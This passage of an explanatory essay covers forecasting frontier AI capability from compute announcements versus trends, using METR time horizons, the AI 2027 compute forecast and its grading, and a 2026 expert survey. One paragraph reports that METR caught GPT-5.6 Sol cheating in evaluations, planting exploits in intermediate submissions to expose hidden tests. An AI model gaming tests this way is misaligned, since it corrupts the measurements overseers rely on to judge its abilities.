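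The group combines its methods as a weighted mixture, which is safer than the Bates and Granger average when the correlation between the methods' errors is unknown. A mixture includes each method's whole range of outcomes, in proportion to its weight. With weights of 69% and 31%, the mixture in the ECI example also has an average of 15.2, but its standard deviation is 5.1 instead of 3.3. The mixture allows for the chance that one of the methods is wrong and gives no extra confidence when they agree.

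### When a run may not happen

A standard deviation of 6 points combines several kinds of uncertainty, which affect the two methods differently. The table uses the 8× run with a 60% chance and k = 10. The error sizes are illustrative.

| Uncertain quantity | Assumption | Error under the surprise rule | Error in a pipeline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the run happens | 60% chance of 8×, otherwise 3× | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
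| Size of the run | Typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Value of k | Typically wrong by 3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Measured score | Typically wrong by 2 points | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The errors differ only in the row for k. The surprise rule multiplies k by the surprise of 0.20, while the pipeline forecast multiplies it by the run's entire growth of 0.90. A pipeline forecaster must also estimate the gain from algorithms and data separately. If that estimate is typically wrong by 4 points, the errors in the last column combine to about 6.

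More information about the run would not remove the measurement error. METR (2026) found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Two forecasters who agreed on the run and on k could therefore still disagree about whose forecast had been right.

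Unlike the other uncertainties, whether the run happens has only two possible outcomes, so it is clearer to keep two scenarios, 16.0 points with the run and 11.8 without it, each with its own probability and range. A single bell curve centered on the average of 14.3 points would peak at a result that corresponds to compute growth of about 5.4×, which nobody is planning.

The two scenarios may be hard to tell apart on a chart of possible ECI gains, because their peaks are only 4.2 points apart and the other errors under the surprise rule combine to about 2.8 points, enough to blur the peaks into one. Separate scenarios are useful when news arrives, because a single wide curve does not show the forecaster how to respond. If the company cancels the run, the forecaster drops the first scenario and moves to 11.8 with a narrower range.

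A common cause can also stop several runs at once, as security concerns did at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. A forecaster should give such a pause its own scenario instead of treating each lab's delay as independent. The AI Futures Project leaves this case out on purpose. Since August, it has forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses the project's forecast dates as ordinary predictions has to add a scenario for a deliberate slowdown and estimate its probability.

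### Testing whether announcements help

To test whether announcements improve on the trend, a forecaster has to save both forecasts before the outcome is known, along with the date, the exact measure and the scoring rule. Vague records can change the result. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04× the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66× the pace of the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. A reader could call the forecast accurate or much too fast, depending on which version they score.

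Even a precisely recorded forecast may be hard to score. In her January forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, Cotra put the 20th and 80th percentiles at around 15 and 40 hours. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon contains that entire range. The tasks used to measure the horizon can also change before the deadline. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, has "getting harder to measure" in its title.

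Once a forecaster has enough saved forecasts, an ordinary regression can test them:

**actual gain − trend forecast = a + b × (pipeline forecast − trend forecast) + error**

The left side is the trend's error. On the right, a captures any general tendency of the trend to be too low, and b measures how much of the gap between the two forecasts turned out to be justified. If b is 0, the announcements added nothing to the trend forecast. If b is 1, the whole gap was justified. A value in between estimates how much weight to give the pipeline forecast.

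Suppose the year in the example ends with a gain of 16 points. The trend forecast was 2 points too low and the gap between the forecasts was 4, so announcements explained half of the gap. A single year is very weak evidence, since either forecast is typically wrong by 4 points or more.

The number of years needed depends on how correlated the errors are. If they are independent, b should be about 0.31, and it would take about nine separate yearly forecasts for b to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If their correlation is 0.6, b should be about 0.07, and it would take nearly 600. In either case, the test would still miss the effect about half the time.

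Forecasting every quarter would not solve this problem, because two one-year forecasts made three months apart share nine months of outcomes, so their errors are largely the same. Separate forecasts for each lab also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because the labs adopt new methods at about the same time. The ECI trend since September 2024 contains only 13 record-setting models, and a few of them could determine the whole result.

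The inputs are easier to test. Dozens of large data centers are scheduled to open each year, so a forecaster can soon learn whether 60% was a sensible probability for a site like the one in the example. Regularly published estimates of chip stocks provide another check. These tests can show whether a pipeline forecast goes wrong before the step that estimates capability, but not whether k is right.

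### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

One detailed pipeline forecast is now old enough to check in this way. In April 2025, Dean projected the world's stock of AI chips from supply-chain capacity. Chips were improving by 1.35× a year, and he expected the number produced to grow 1.65× a year, for total growth of about 2.25× a year. The stock would rise from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027.

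He based the 1.65× on the two inputs he thought would limit production: advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. He expected the raw capacity of both to double each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Silicon wafers were not a limit, because in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer.

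Dean used companies' announced budgets mainly to divide this supply between them. Microsoft, for instance, had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. He assumed 70% would go to servers, which would buy the equivalent of 2.4 million H100s. His estimates for Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI total 9.7 million, compared with expected production of 11 million for the year. A forecaster who added the budgets to the projected supply would have counted most of the chips twice.

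The forecast for 2025 and 2026 can be compared with later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the world's AI computing capacity | 2.25× a year | about 2.6× a year |
| Average stock of the leading company in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | about 0.9 million at OpenAI |
| Largest training run finished by February 2026 | 4×10²⁷ FLOP | probably no larger than GPT-4.5's, at a few times 10²⁶ |

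The 0.9 million figure assumes that OpenAI's stock grew at a steady percentage rate from about 390,000 to 1.74 million over the year. The first two forecasts were close, but the forecast training run was about ten times too large. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in early 2026, it also found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. The group stressed that it was extremely uncertain about this because companies reveal so little about training compute.

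The supply-chain method worked well for chips but failed at the step from chips to a training run. Dean had assumed that the leading company would use 40% of its compute for training runs, with about half of that going to pre-training in 2025. Instead, OpenAI found that it could build a better model than GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. Even GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used only between a seventh and a quarter of the 4×10²⁷ FLOP if its run lasted as long as GPT-4.5's.

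Time horizons nevertheless stayed close to the pace of the group's model. If the compute estimates are right, the scenario's figure for training compute was too high and its figure for capability per unit of compute was too low, and the two errors partly canceled. A capability forecast can therefore be fairly accurate even when its pipeline component is wrong.

Older forecasts had a similar problem with larger consequences. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander writes that timelines models by Cotra and Tom Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But they put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when it was more like 200%. Over five years, the difference between 1.3× and 3× a year compounds to a factor of about 65 in effective compute. Cotra had relied mainly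 on a paper about AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, and progress there was slower than at the frontier.

### What the 65% and 75% grades measure

The AI Futures Project compared 15 of *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions with what had happened by early 2026 and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A pace of 50% means that a quantity has moved half as fast as predicted.

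The 65% covers much more than compute. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to research speed was well below the prediction, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level.

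Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. The group averaged by category to keep these from dominating the grade, because it considers capability a better guide to the pace of progress. When it averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The compute predictions evidently did better than most of the others, so the headline grade understates how accurate the predictions about the pipeline's inputs were.

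In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, or about 75%. This is weak evidence that progress had moved closer to the forecast, because the group had removed the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the score was disappointing. The later grade is therefore an even poorer test of the pipeline than the first.

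Neither grade shows whether using announcements improved on a trend forecast, because the scenario combined its assumptions into one path and there is no saved trend forecast of the same quantities. Grading that path can show that it was too fast, but the regression needs two forecasts.

The group did handle compute sensibly when it turned the 65% into new dates. At that pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters set up their newer model to reproduce those dates with no slowdown in compute or hiring. They then added the expected slowdown, which moved the transition to mid-2028 through mid-2030. As under the surprise rule, only the expected departure from past input growth changed the forecast.

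A harder test of the scenario is due at the end of 2026. By then, the central path that looked accurate at 1.04× reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. The best measured figure in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take more than five doublings, one about every six weeks. The path steepens so sharply that being on pace in early 2026 was weak evidence about the rest of the year. Naam points out that, on everyday work, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted.

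### The panel that forecast 3.4 hours

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AI experts, people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") and members of the public forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

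METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, before the survey closed. The model's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts'. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the year's record will probably exceed all three medians, if METR's measurements are still good enough to tell.

The experts' median was close to a plain trend forecast. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run figure. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. We can therefore learn more from the panel's result about the choice of trend than about announced data centers, though we can't tell from a median how much each person relied on either.

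Pipeline information about a finished model, rather than about new chips, would have helped the forecast. The AI Futures Project dates Mythos Preview to 7 April and the start of its internal use at Anthropic to 24 February. When the survey opened, Anthropic had therefore already announced the model that doubled the record, but METR had not yet added it to its chart. A forecaster who checked for finished models awaiting measurement could have treated part of the year's gain as already committed.
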